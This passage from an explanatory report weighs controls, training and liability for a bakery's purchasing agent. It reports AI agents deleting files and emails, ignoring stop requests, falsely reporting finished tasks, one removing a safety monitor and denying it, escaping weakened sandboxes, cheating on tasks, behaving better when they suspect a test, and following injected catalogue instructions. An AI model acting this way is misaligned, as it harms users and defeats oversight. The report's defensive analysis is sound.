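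Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever commands that file contains. Pellow's manager needs a request like "Pay $640 for 40 sacks of flour; the usual order is 4."

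### Spending limits and signed authorisations

A spending limit puts a ceiling on direct losses without anyone having to judge individual payments. If the agent can spend $1,000 a day and Pellow takes three days to notice that something is wrong, then

maximum direct loss = $1,000 × 3 = $3,000.

The most an agent can spend depends on when its limit resets and whether the limit covers all its cards. If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent could spend $4,000 between Monday noon and Thursday noon, because those 72 hours fall on four calendar days. A second card with the same limit would double the total.

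New payment systems for agents turn such limits into signed records. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to its overview, standardisation will continue in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs for that purchase. A user who will be away signs an "open mandate" in advance, which contains the limits and identifies the agent by its cryptographic key. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in a "closed mandate" for that purchase and signs it with its key. The merchant then checks the goods against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. These checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, so that a persuasive message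 cannot change their results.

The limits can cover the size of each payment, the total budget, payees, payment frequency and dates. In one example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and thirteen seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. The total budget, $1,000 in another example, covers all payments under a mandate and does not renew each day. To set a daily limit, Pellow could sign a week's worth of $1,000 mandates at a time, one for each day. The budget check works only if the verifier keeps a running total. Pellow should also check whether amounts are in dollars or cents, because confusing them would make a limit a hundred times too high or too low. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example.

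Mastercard has published a similar system, Verifiable Intent. Its specification lets software enforce limits on amounts and approved merchants, while descriptive fields only provide information. For example, software can enforce "at most $200, from these three mills", but not "flour suitable for sourdough".

AP2 also produces signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together establish what the user authorised and what the agent bought, although others must decide how disputes are settled because the specification does not cover it. An adjudicator deciding whether Pellow should lose its stake could use these records to check whether an order was within the agent's authority, but not whether the order made sense.

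### Harm that costs the agent nothing

Pellow's stake is $50,000, nearly seventeen times the $3,000 that the agent could spend before anyone noticed. The spending limit does little to protect the stake, because the agent could forfeit it without spending anything, for example by passing on a competitor's price. The limit could even cause a forfeiture if the agent orders an oven part for $1,400 and the bank then refuses the payment, because Pellow would have placed an order it does not honour. To avoid this, the harness has to check the remaining budget before the agent places the order.

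An agent can commit its user to a payment before it spends any money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A limit on his card would not have prevented the agreement, but requiring a person to approve any commitment might have.

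Yao's other example cost the agent's operator no money. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had let the agent write blog posts and had not read this one before it appeared. Shapira and colleagues saw agents disclose sensitive information and spread libel to other agents, neither of which required a payment. Their agents also used computing resources without limit, which a cap on the computing bill would have contained. Deleting the two databases, like publishing the blog post, required no payment.

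For these harms Pellow must rely on the other controls. An undo period helps with deletion, and denying the agent access to secrets helps with disclosure. False statements are harder to prevent, because an agent that can write to suppliers can write something untrue. A person can approve the most important messages, but probably not all of them, since many of the 400 weekly actions are messages.

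### Logs and the stop switch

The three days in Pellow's calculation depend on how often someone reads the log. Reading it every day would cut the maximum direct loss from $3,000 to $1,000. A daily limit of $333 would do the same, but it would also block many ordinary orders. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of software developers who worked with agents logged or audited the agents' actions.

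The log should come from the harness, which records every tool call, rather than from the agent's own account of its work. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A log can't undo the disclosure of a price, but it may help Pellow contest a false accusation. Because it may also prove a true accusation, a deployer could be tempted to keep poor records unless the marketplace requires good ones.

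The usefulness of a stop switch depends on how it works. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction apparently dropped out when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

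Yue's message to stop was text that the model might not follow. A reliable switch ends the program or cancels its credentials, and works from anywhere. Even that would hardly have helped PocketOS, because the damage took nine seconds. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If Pellow cancels the agent's card between the order and the payment, someone has to pay the supplier by hand or Pellow may lose its stake.

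### The work that tight permissions remove

Deployers have many controls available, and narrower access would have prevented both database deletions without any change to a model's weights. A developer might therefore argue that deployers have all the control they need, and might defend terms that make customers responsible for setting limits on the same ground. Removing all of an agent's tools and credentials would even eliminate the risk of it losing Pellow's stake, but the agent would then be unable to buy flour.

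The same is true in Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, where the read-only token that blocks the attack also blocks the user's next task, fixing some broken code. The task after that may need another repository. Pellow has a similar choice with its old quotes. It could run a separate session for each supplier, with access to only that supplier's quotes, and use an ordinary program to compare the final prices. Each session would have to end before the next began, because what an agent has read stays in its working text after it loses access to the source. This would stop the agent from leaking prices between suppliers, but the agent would no longer know, while negotiating, whether an offer was any good, and Pellow might pay more for its flour.

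Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which an agent starts with little access and uses a limited budget to get more for short periods. Riskier access uses more of the budget. If a session already involves one of private data, strangers' content and an outside channel, extra access uses 1.5 times the basic amount. If it involves two, extra access uses 3 times the basic amount, and the system refuses the third. They have not yet tested how well this works. It also would not help with Pellow's purchasing, which in its present form needs all three.

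A restriction that halves the chance of forfeiture saves Pellow $5,000 a year, so it makes sense for Pellow only if the work it prevents is worth less than that. No restriction short of switching the agent off will prevent every failure, because some failures are permitted actions done badly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. An order for the wrong oven part, from an approved supplier and under the spending limit, would pass all of Pellow's automatic checks. If Pellow then refuses to pay for it, the suppliers can claim the stake. How often the agent makes such mistakes depends mostly on the model.

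## Changing the model itself: training, updates, fine-tuning and switching

A developer could train its model to compare part numbers more carefully, and every agent built on that model would order fewer wrong parts. Pellow cannot do this, because it never receives the weights of its hosted model. The developer also decides which instructions take priority when two conflict, what the model refuses to do, and when a new version replaces the old one. Pellow can still buy extra training where a developer sells it, run an open-weight model, or switch to another developer.

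### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI publishes the order of precedence it intends in its Model Spec, a long public description of how its models should behave (last revised in October 2026). Other leading developers have begun to publish similar documents (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026). OpenAI writes the rules and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Developers" direct their applications within those rules, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean businesses that build on its models, such as Pellow, so they are listed as deployers in the table below.

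OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the one with higher authority applies.

| Level | What belongs to it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's hard rules | Nobody |
| System | Rules that OpenAI can vary between products | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer's instructions, such as Pellow's system prompt | OpenAI |
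| User | The user's requests, and defaults such as truthfulness | The deployer, or the user by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults on matters such as tone | Anyone, even by implication |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one and found this order essentially unchanged. Pellow's system prompt outranks anything its staff type later but cannot override OpenAI's hard rules. Text that arrives through a tool ranks lowest, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives it no authority by default. A model that followed the rules perfectly would therefore ignore the line the dishonest seller hid in its catalogue. How closely a real model follows the rules depends on its training.

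OpenAI's October revision did move one rule that matters for a stake, the control of side effects, from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. Pellow should still be careful with an instruction such as "complete every order, whatever it takes", which could switch off a default that would have protected its money.

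OpenAI also added a root-level rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. Pellow tests its agent on a copy of the marketplace with invented suppliers. If the model took more care whenever it suspected a test, Pellow's results would make the agent look more careful than it is on the real marketplace.

The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI's models do not fully meet. OpenAI says this is because training may lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can learn the right answers for reasons that don't hold in new situations. A deployer can do nothing about any of these causes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed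 a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Refusals, filters and new versions

OpenAI's hard rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or physical injury, break the law or undermine the order of precedence. They give Pellow little protection, because leaking a flour quote usually does none of these. Pellow is responsible for enforcing the marketplace's rules.

Developers also run filters, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and they can tighten these without retraining the model. Such safeguards can make one model into two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under both names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

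A stricter filter can cause a forfeiture as well as prevent one. Bakers dip pretzels in lye, a dangerous chemical. If a new filter stopped Pellow's agent between ordering the lye and paying for it, the supplier could complain that Pellow did not honour the order.

Developers release new versions in quick succession. The security company Gray Swan tests new models as they appear, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists three models from Google's Gemini 4 series dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 and two from OpenAI dated 17 November. Customers can often keep using a specific dated version for a while, but the developer eventually retires it. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

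An update may improve one kind of conduct and worsen another, as when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Pellow's best protection is to keep its old tests. If it has saved 80 catalogue pages containing hidden instructions and the previous version's results on them, it can test a new version on them for about $80, at the assumed $1 a run. With 60 days' notice, it would then have time to rewrite the prompt, narrow the agent's permissions or look for another model.

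### A direct comparison of training and prompting

Tu and Tu measured the effects of training and of instructions on the same tasks. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with about 4 billion weights, and wrote 2,000 tasks for it, keeping 500 for testing. The model worked at a command line and with simulated online services. One simple task was to read a bug report and suggest a repair, so changing any file counted as excessive. A harder task was to copy information from a code-hosting service into a database, which required write permission. Some tasks contained bait, such as a secret the model did not need to read.

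A checking program, hidden from the model, examined every action before it ran and again afterwards. It scored the action from 0 to 1 on each of six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the system, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting effects. Tu and Tu had set the amount of each that a task needed. For each kind,

excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0),

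so the model lost nothing by using authority that the task required. A run counted as a "safe success" only if the model finished the task, gathered enough evidence for its answer, left everything else in the correct state and stayed within the authority it needed.

In training, the model made eight attempts at each task, and the software adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Success added 0.60 to the reward, and sufficient evidence added 0.20. A serious attempt at a blocked action could subtract 0.75, nearly cancelling both. Smaller terms penalised excess authority and long or repetitive work, and rewarded the model for correctly handing a problem to a person.

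Tu and Tu then ran the model before and after training under three system prompts, with 1,648 runs for each combination. The table shows the rate of safe success.

| System prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including rules on least privilege | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| The same prompt without those rules | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% |

Training added 36 percentage points under the full prompt. The least-privilege rules added less than one point before training and nothing afterward. The one-line prompt also left out directions for using the tools, so its lower score does not reflect restraint alone.

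These figures overstate how much training improved the model's restraint, because the safe success rate also rises when the model finishes more tasks. Before training, the model finished 65.53% of tasks under the full prompt, and in 3.88% of all runs it finished the task but overstepped. After training, those figures were 98.36% and 0.73%. About 33 points of the 36-point gain in safe success therefore came from finishing more tasks, and only about three from overstepping less.

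The prompt's wording may also have still affected how often the model overstepped after training. The trained model finished the task but overstepped in about 12 runs under the full prompt, 16 without the least-privilege rules and 24 with the one-line prompt. The difference between 12 and 16 could easily be chance. Still, a deployer with a well-trained model would be unwise to delete its safety instructions just because two success rates were identical.

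Better evidence of restraint comes from 200 test tasks of kinds the model had not seen in training. The untrained model went for the bait 79 times and attempted 52 forbidden reads. The trained model did neither, and all 1,020 of its runs succeeded safely, compared with 689 before training.

The results come from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random starting points. The other two reached lower safe success rates, 85.98% and 86.29%, partly because those models sometimes produced malformed tool calls. Tu and Tu generated most of the tasks from templates, and even the unfamiliar kinds of task used the same simulated environment and checking program. A large hosted model would probably start with a higher completion rate than this small one, and so have less to gain.

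### How well training carries over

The trained model did much worse outside Tu and Tu's own environment. They tried it on the test from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, in which a weak tool fails temporarily and a more powerful one is available. With that test's ordinary prompt, training made no measurable difference. The model used excessive privilege in 45.2% of cases before training and 45.0% afterwards.

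An instruction to use the least privilege then lowered the rate by 4.0 points in the untrained model and by 7.2 in the trained one. After Tu and Tu trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the outside test, the rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it, a difference of 11.4 points. Training seems to have given the model an ability that a suitable prompt could bring out. If this holds more widely, the value of Pellow's afternoon of rewriting depends partly on work the developer has already done.

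Developers have had mixed results getting training to carry over to new situations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is a different task from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This resembles Tu and Tu's result, in which the model learned its training environment thoroughly but behaved much as before elsewhere.

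A larger change appeared between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A very similar fault let an agent delete PocketOS's database with a token it had found. A deployer that moved to the new version would get the improvement without changing its prompt.

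It is harder to know how much of that fall would appear in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it thinks it is being tested. The test also covers only one kind of fault.

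Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that some training improved little beyond the test it resembled. A developer can usually do something about a fault it has found and can reproduce. But it cannot promise that the fix will work on a wholesale marketplace for bakery supplies, and it may never learn of a failure there unless Pellow reports it.

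### Fine-tuning a hosted model

Some developers let customers change a hosted model slightly through fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples of the behavior it wants, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, which the customer uses through the same interface. In 2025 OpenAI sold fine-tuning for several of its GPT-4.1 models. For o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, customers could supply a grading program instead of example answers. Amazon's cloud business offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

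The developer chooses which models customers can fine-tune, and these are often older or smaller than its best. It can also withdraw them. When OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, it also shut down the versions that customers had fine-tuned. Before paying for training, Pellow would have to check which models its developer currently lets customers fine-tune and when any of them will be retired.

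Fine-tuning on examples may also do less than the customer hopes. Song and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on transcripts from Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits differed most from Gemma's. They trained one version to imitate Opus and another to prefer Opus's way of doing a task to its own. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, and 0.601 and 0.607 afterwards. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

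Training may have worked much better for Tu and Tu because their model learned from its own attempts, each graded by a program, while Song and colleagues' model copied another model's finished work. However, the two experiments also used different models and measured different things. For Pellow, the comparison suggests that a program to check whether each order was correct could be more useful than old orders to copy.

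Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that the developer trained into the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less severely. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and developers have since had time to add checks, but fine-tuning on harmless examples may still do damage. Tu and Tu trained their model for restraint, but it too got worse at some kinds of task in the outside test.

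Suppose Pellow fine-tunes its model on 500 successful purchases. In every example, the agent reads a catalogue page, finds what it needs and buys it. The model might become better at choosing oven parts but also more inclined to follow any instructions it finds on a catalogue page. A test that measures only whether orders are correct would miss the second change, so Pellow would also need to repeat its tests with hidden instructions.

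### Open weights and the means to retrain them

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can retrain its own copy, and nobody else can retire that copy or tighten a filter on it. Capable open-weight models are now available. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and a month later it led open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

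Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A business that chooses an open-weight model so that it can correct the model's mistakes may therefore have to accept a less accurate model.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A deployer inherits that choice but could reverse some of the effect by training the model on such material. Open weights therefore allow a deployer to remove precautions as well as add them.

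The hardware needed to retrain a model depends mainly on the model's size. Each weight commonly takes two bytes of memory, so 4 billion weights need 8 gigabytes. Tu and Tu trained their model on two gaming-class graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of the largest open-weight models, needs 2,000 gigabytes. It would take 63 such cards just to hold the weights, and more to train them, because training uses additional memory. Even Song and colleagues, at Seoul National University, could fine-tune only one of the 18 models they studied, which had 12 billion weights.

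Tu and Tu saved memory with a common method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Take a square block of 2,560 × 2,560 weights, or about 6.6 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin blocks, *B* with 2,560 × 32 numbers and *A* with 32 × 2,560, and combines them:

new block = original block + constant × *B* × *A*.

The product of *B* and *A* has the same shape as the original block, but the two thin blocks together contain only 163,840 numbers, 2.5% as many as the original. They work only with the model they were trained for, so Pellow would have to train new ones if it switched models.

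Preparation is probably the greater difficulty for a small firm. Tu and Tu needed a simulated environment, 1,500 training tasks, a judgement of how much authority each task required, and programs to check the outcomes. Coding agents wrote most of the code and tasks under supervision, which makes such work cheaper than it once was. The first third of the training also produced 98% of the improvement. But two of the three runs came out noticeably worse, and a firm that trained only once and tested carelessly could have deployed one of them.

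Suppose Pellow pays an engineer $15,000 (200 hours at $75 an hour) to retrain the model, and this halves the chance of forfeiture. Pellow would save $5,000 a year and take three years to recover the cost, even if the servers cost no more than the hosted model did. By then a much better model will almost certainly have appeared. Fifty bakeries with similar agents could share the work for $300 each, and an agent vendor could do it for them. Some companies rent out training on open-weight models, as Thinking Machines has done since 2025 with its Tinker service, so customers don't have to buy hardware, though they still have to decide what good purchasing looks like.

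Retraining is most attractive for a fault with a known trigger. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Google's open-weight Gemma 3. When the researchers repeatedly rejected the 27-billion-parameter model's answers, it became more likely to break rules, and the share of runs in which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions, with a narration of the work, reduced the rule-breaking. The researchers call these results preliminary. But suppliers often reject a negotiating agent's offers, so Pellow would benefit from including long runs of refused offers in its tests, whatever model it uses.

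### Switching to another model

Most deployers can influence a model's training only by choosing a different model, and models differ greatly. Gray Swan measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging each model's results over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success but defeats its purpose, or if it crosses a boundary to succeed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

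| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Instructions have a smaller effect on average. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that strict instructions cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, though they increased it in four. A deployer using one of the worst models in the table could probably achieve more by switching models than by any amount of rewriting the instructions.

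A deployer can't judge a model by its developer alone, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Song and colleagues likewise found large differences in working habits between Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models, and warn against choosing an agent by its family. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated the most, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A deployer that wants to be able to retrain its model may therefore have to start with one that is more in need of retraining.

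Some risk also remains after switching models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, which makes it harder for developers to improve their models' results by training on the test. But its scenarios do not involve buying flour, so a rate of 0.8% on them does not mean that Pellow's agent would break the marketplace's rules in 0.8% of its orders.

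To protect against the dishonest seller's trick, Pellow should look at how well models resist attack. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 competition, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the easiest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, twenty attempts would break the weaker model 91% of the time and the stronger one 6% of the time. A hundred attempts would break the stronger model 26% of the time. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figures for a persistent one may be higher.

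Changing models also costs money, because Pellow would have to adapt the harness and test its prompt again. If the move cost $6,000 and halved the chance of forfeiture, Pellow would recover the money in a little over 14 months. That is far better value than retraining for $15,000, provided the new developer does not replace the model before then. A customer of a platform that selects the model itself, such as HubSpot's Breeze, would have to leave the platform to change models.

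Pellow's ability to switch models gives the developer an indirect reason to care about Pellow's stake. The developer would lose $24,000 a year in fees if Pellow left, more than twice Pellow's expected forfeiture, and buyers who can see which models are safer may pay more for them. But this incentive works only if customers can tell that the developer's model was at fault. With a 20% chance of forfeiture each year, Pellow expects to lose its stake about once in five years. It could learn very little from a single loss about whether another model would have done better, so it has to rely on its own tests and on published comparisons like Gray Swan's.

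## How much precaution each party takes when the deployer pays

Pellow can protect its stake by having a manager approve the agent's riskiest actions, and the developer can protect it by retraining the model. Whether either does so depends on what the precaution costs and who keeps the saving.

### Two precautions against one loss

Suppose that approvals cost Pellow $2,000 a year. At the rates assumed earlier, this pays a manager to check about 38 of the agent's 400 weekly actions. The approvals cut the yearly chance of forfeiture by 8 percentage points, from 20% to 12%, and so save

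0.08 × $50,000 = $4,000 a year.

The developer, for its part, could train the model to ignore instructions hidden in catalogue pages. The work costs $1 million and lasts a year, until a new version replaces the model. It cuts the chance of forfeiture by the same 8 points for Pellow and for each of 999 other customers with similar agents and stakes, so it saves

1,000 × $4,000 = $4 million.

Each precaution saves more than it costs, and together they reduce the chance of forfeiture to 4%. The table shows yearly figures per customer, with the cost of the training fix spread over all 1,000 customers.

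| Precautions | Expected forfeitures | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Approvals only | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Training fix only | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Now let the developer bear a share *s* of every forfeiture. It makes the fix if its part of the saving exceeds the cost:

*s* × $4 million > $1 million, so *s* > 0.25.

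Pellow keeps up the approvals if

(1 − *s*) × $4,000 > $2,000, so *s* < 0.5.

Any share between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore leads the developer to make the fix and Pellow to pay for approvals. At *s* = 0, Pellow pays for approvals but the developer does not make the fix, and the total cost across all customers is $8 million a year instead of $5 million. At *s* = 1, the developer makes the fix but Pellow stops the approvals, and the total is $7 million.

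A bigger stake might persuade Pellow to stop using the agent, but it would not change the developer's decision at *s* = 0.

Both parties may lose other things when an agent fails. The fix costs the developer $12,500 for each of the 80 forfeitures it prevents a year, so even at *s* = 0 the developer would make the fix if every forfeiture cost it more than that in lost business. A customer who leaves stops paying $24,000 a year in fees. If half of this is profit, the developer loses $12,000 in the first year, which is slightly too little to justify the fix even if every customer who forfeits a stake leaves. The loss over two years would be enough, provided that customers blamed the model and not their own prompts. Similarly, Pellow would continue its approvals at *s* = 1 if a forfeiture cost it another $25,000, perhaps because suppliers stopped dealing with it.

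### When it would not matter who pays

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain easily, they will take the same precautions no matter who has to pay for the damage. At *s* = 0, the developer could offer the retrained model for $25,500 a year instead of $24,000. Each customer would pay $1,500 more and save $4,000 in expected forfeitures. The developer would collect an extra $1.5 million for work that cost $1 million. If it refused, a competitor could make the fix and take its customers.

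The parties could strike a similar bargain if the developer bore every forfeiture. The developer could give Pellow a $3,000 discount for keeping up the approvals. Pellow would gain $1,000 after paying its manager, and the developer would save $4,000 in forfeitures. The developer would raise its prices to cover the remaining forfeitures, so customers would still pay for them. The value of *s* would affect the price of the model but not the precautions.

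For this to work, customers have to see the improvement, be willing to pay for it and be able to switch easily. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) show in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* how much depends on customers seeing the improvement. In their model, a professional (the "operator"), such as a doctor or an engineer, asks an AI system whether a risky action is safe. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The operator can pay to check the answer before acting on it. If the decision harms someone else, the law makes either the operator or the developer pay.

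When buyers can see how accurate the system is, making only the operator pay for harm gives the best possible result. The operator checks as much as is worthwhile, and the developer recovers the value of every improvement through its price. De Chiara and colleagues note that Hay and Spier reached a similar result for ordinary products in 2005, as long as users could afford to pay for the harm they caused. A stake ensures that the operator can pay for harm up to the stake's size, but it doesn't help buyers see the developer's work.

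### Hidden conduct and customers who wait

De Chiara and colleagues find that when buyers cannot see how accurate a model is, holding only the operator liable leads the developer to invest nothing in accuracy. Buyers pay for the accuracy they expect, so a developer that spends more on it cannot charge more. A high price also cannot signal that a model is good, because that generally requires better models to cost more to supply to each customer, and in the paper's analysis they do not.

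Pellow is close to this position, because it loses its stake too rarely to notice the fix from its own experience. But across 1,000 customers, forfeitures would fall from about 200 a year to about 120, a drop that would almost never happen by chance. If the marketplace published its forfeitures by model, buyers could see the effect of the fix within a year. Published tests such as Gray Swan's comparison of models also help, though they cover other tasks.

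The developer has the same difficulty checking on Pellow. It could pay for approvals, but it cannot see whether the manager reads the requests. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each, and a discount might not get the manager to spend much longer.

Even a visible fix can go unfunded if every customer waits for the others to pay. Suppose the developer asks each of its 1,000 customers for a voluntary $1,000. Pellow gets the safer model without paying if enough others contribute, and its thousandth of the cost will not fund the fix if they don't. Pellow therefore does better by keeping its money either way, and so does every other customer. The developer can avoid this by selling the retrained model only to customers who pay the higher price, but it then has to run two versions. An agent vendor that buys for hundreds of businesses could also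 bargain on their behalf.

Customers may not value safety enough. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". A stake should make safety sell better, because a failure then costs the buyer $50,000. But a small firm that has never lost a stake may not believe its risk is 20% a year. And because switching models costs money, a developer can lag behind its competitors for some time before its customers leave.

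### Why no split of the loss produces full care

If bargaining fails, both parties in Pellow's case would still take their precautions if the developer bore between a quarter and half of the loss. The developer needs to bear at least a quarter, which is the cost of its fix divided by the saving, and Pellow needs to bear at least half. These minimum shares leave room for a split because both precautions cost little relative to what they save. If the minimums added up to more than the whole loss, no split could meet both.

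This can happen when precautions overlap. Suppose that approvals and the training fix each prevent 40% of the forfeitures that would otherwise occur. Either one alone still cuts the chance of forfeiture from 20% to 12%, but both together cut it to 7.2% instead of 4%, because they sometimes prevent the same mistake. Once one party has taken its precaution, the other's lowers the chance by only 4.8 points, which saves $2,400 per customer. That is still more than the cost of the fix ($1,000) or approvals ($2,000). But the developer will now add the fix to approvals only if it bears at least 42% of the loss, and Pellow will add approvals to the fix only if it bears at least 83%. At *s* = 0.3, each party takes its precaution only if the other does not.

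Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found a more general obstacle when team members share what they produce and nobody can observe how hard each one works. As Rasmusen (1987) summarizes the result, no contract that divides all of the team's output among its members can get them to choose the efficient level of effort.

The argument applies to precautions that people can adjust by small amounts. Pellow can approve a few more actions each week, and the developer can add a few more training tasks. Each should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss. A party that bears half the loss stops earlier, when its last dollar prevents two dollars of loss, because it saves only one of those dollars. Each party would spend the full amount only if it bore the entire loss, and one loss cannot be charged in full to both.

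Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let *x* be the team's output, *a*ᵢ the effort of member *i* and *v*ᵢ the cost of that effort. Preventing a dollar of loss counts as producing a dollar. Effort is efficient when, for every member,

extra output from a little more effort = extra cost, or ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

If member *i* receives a fraction *w*ᵢ of each extra dollar, self-interest leads to

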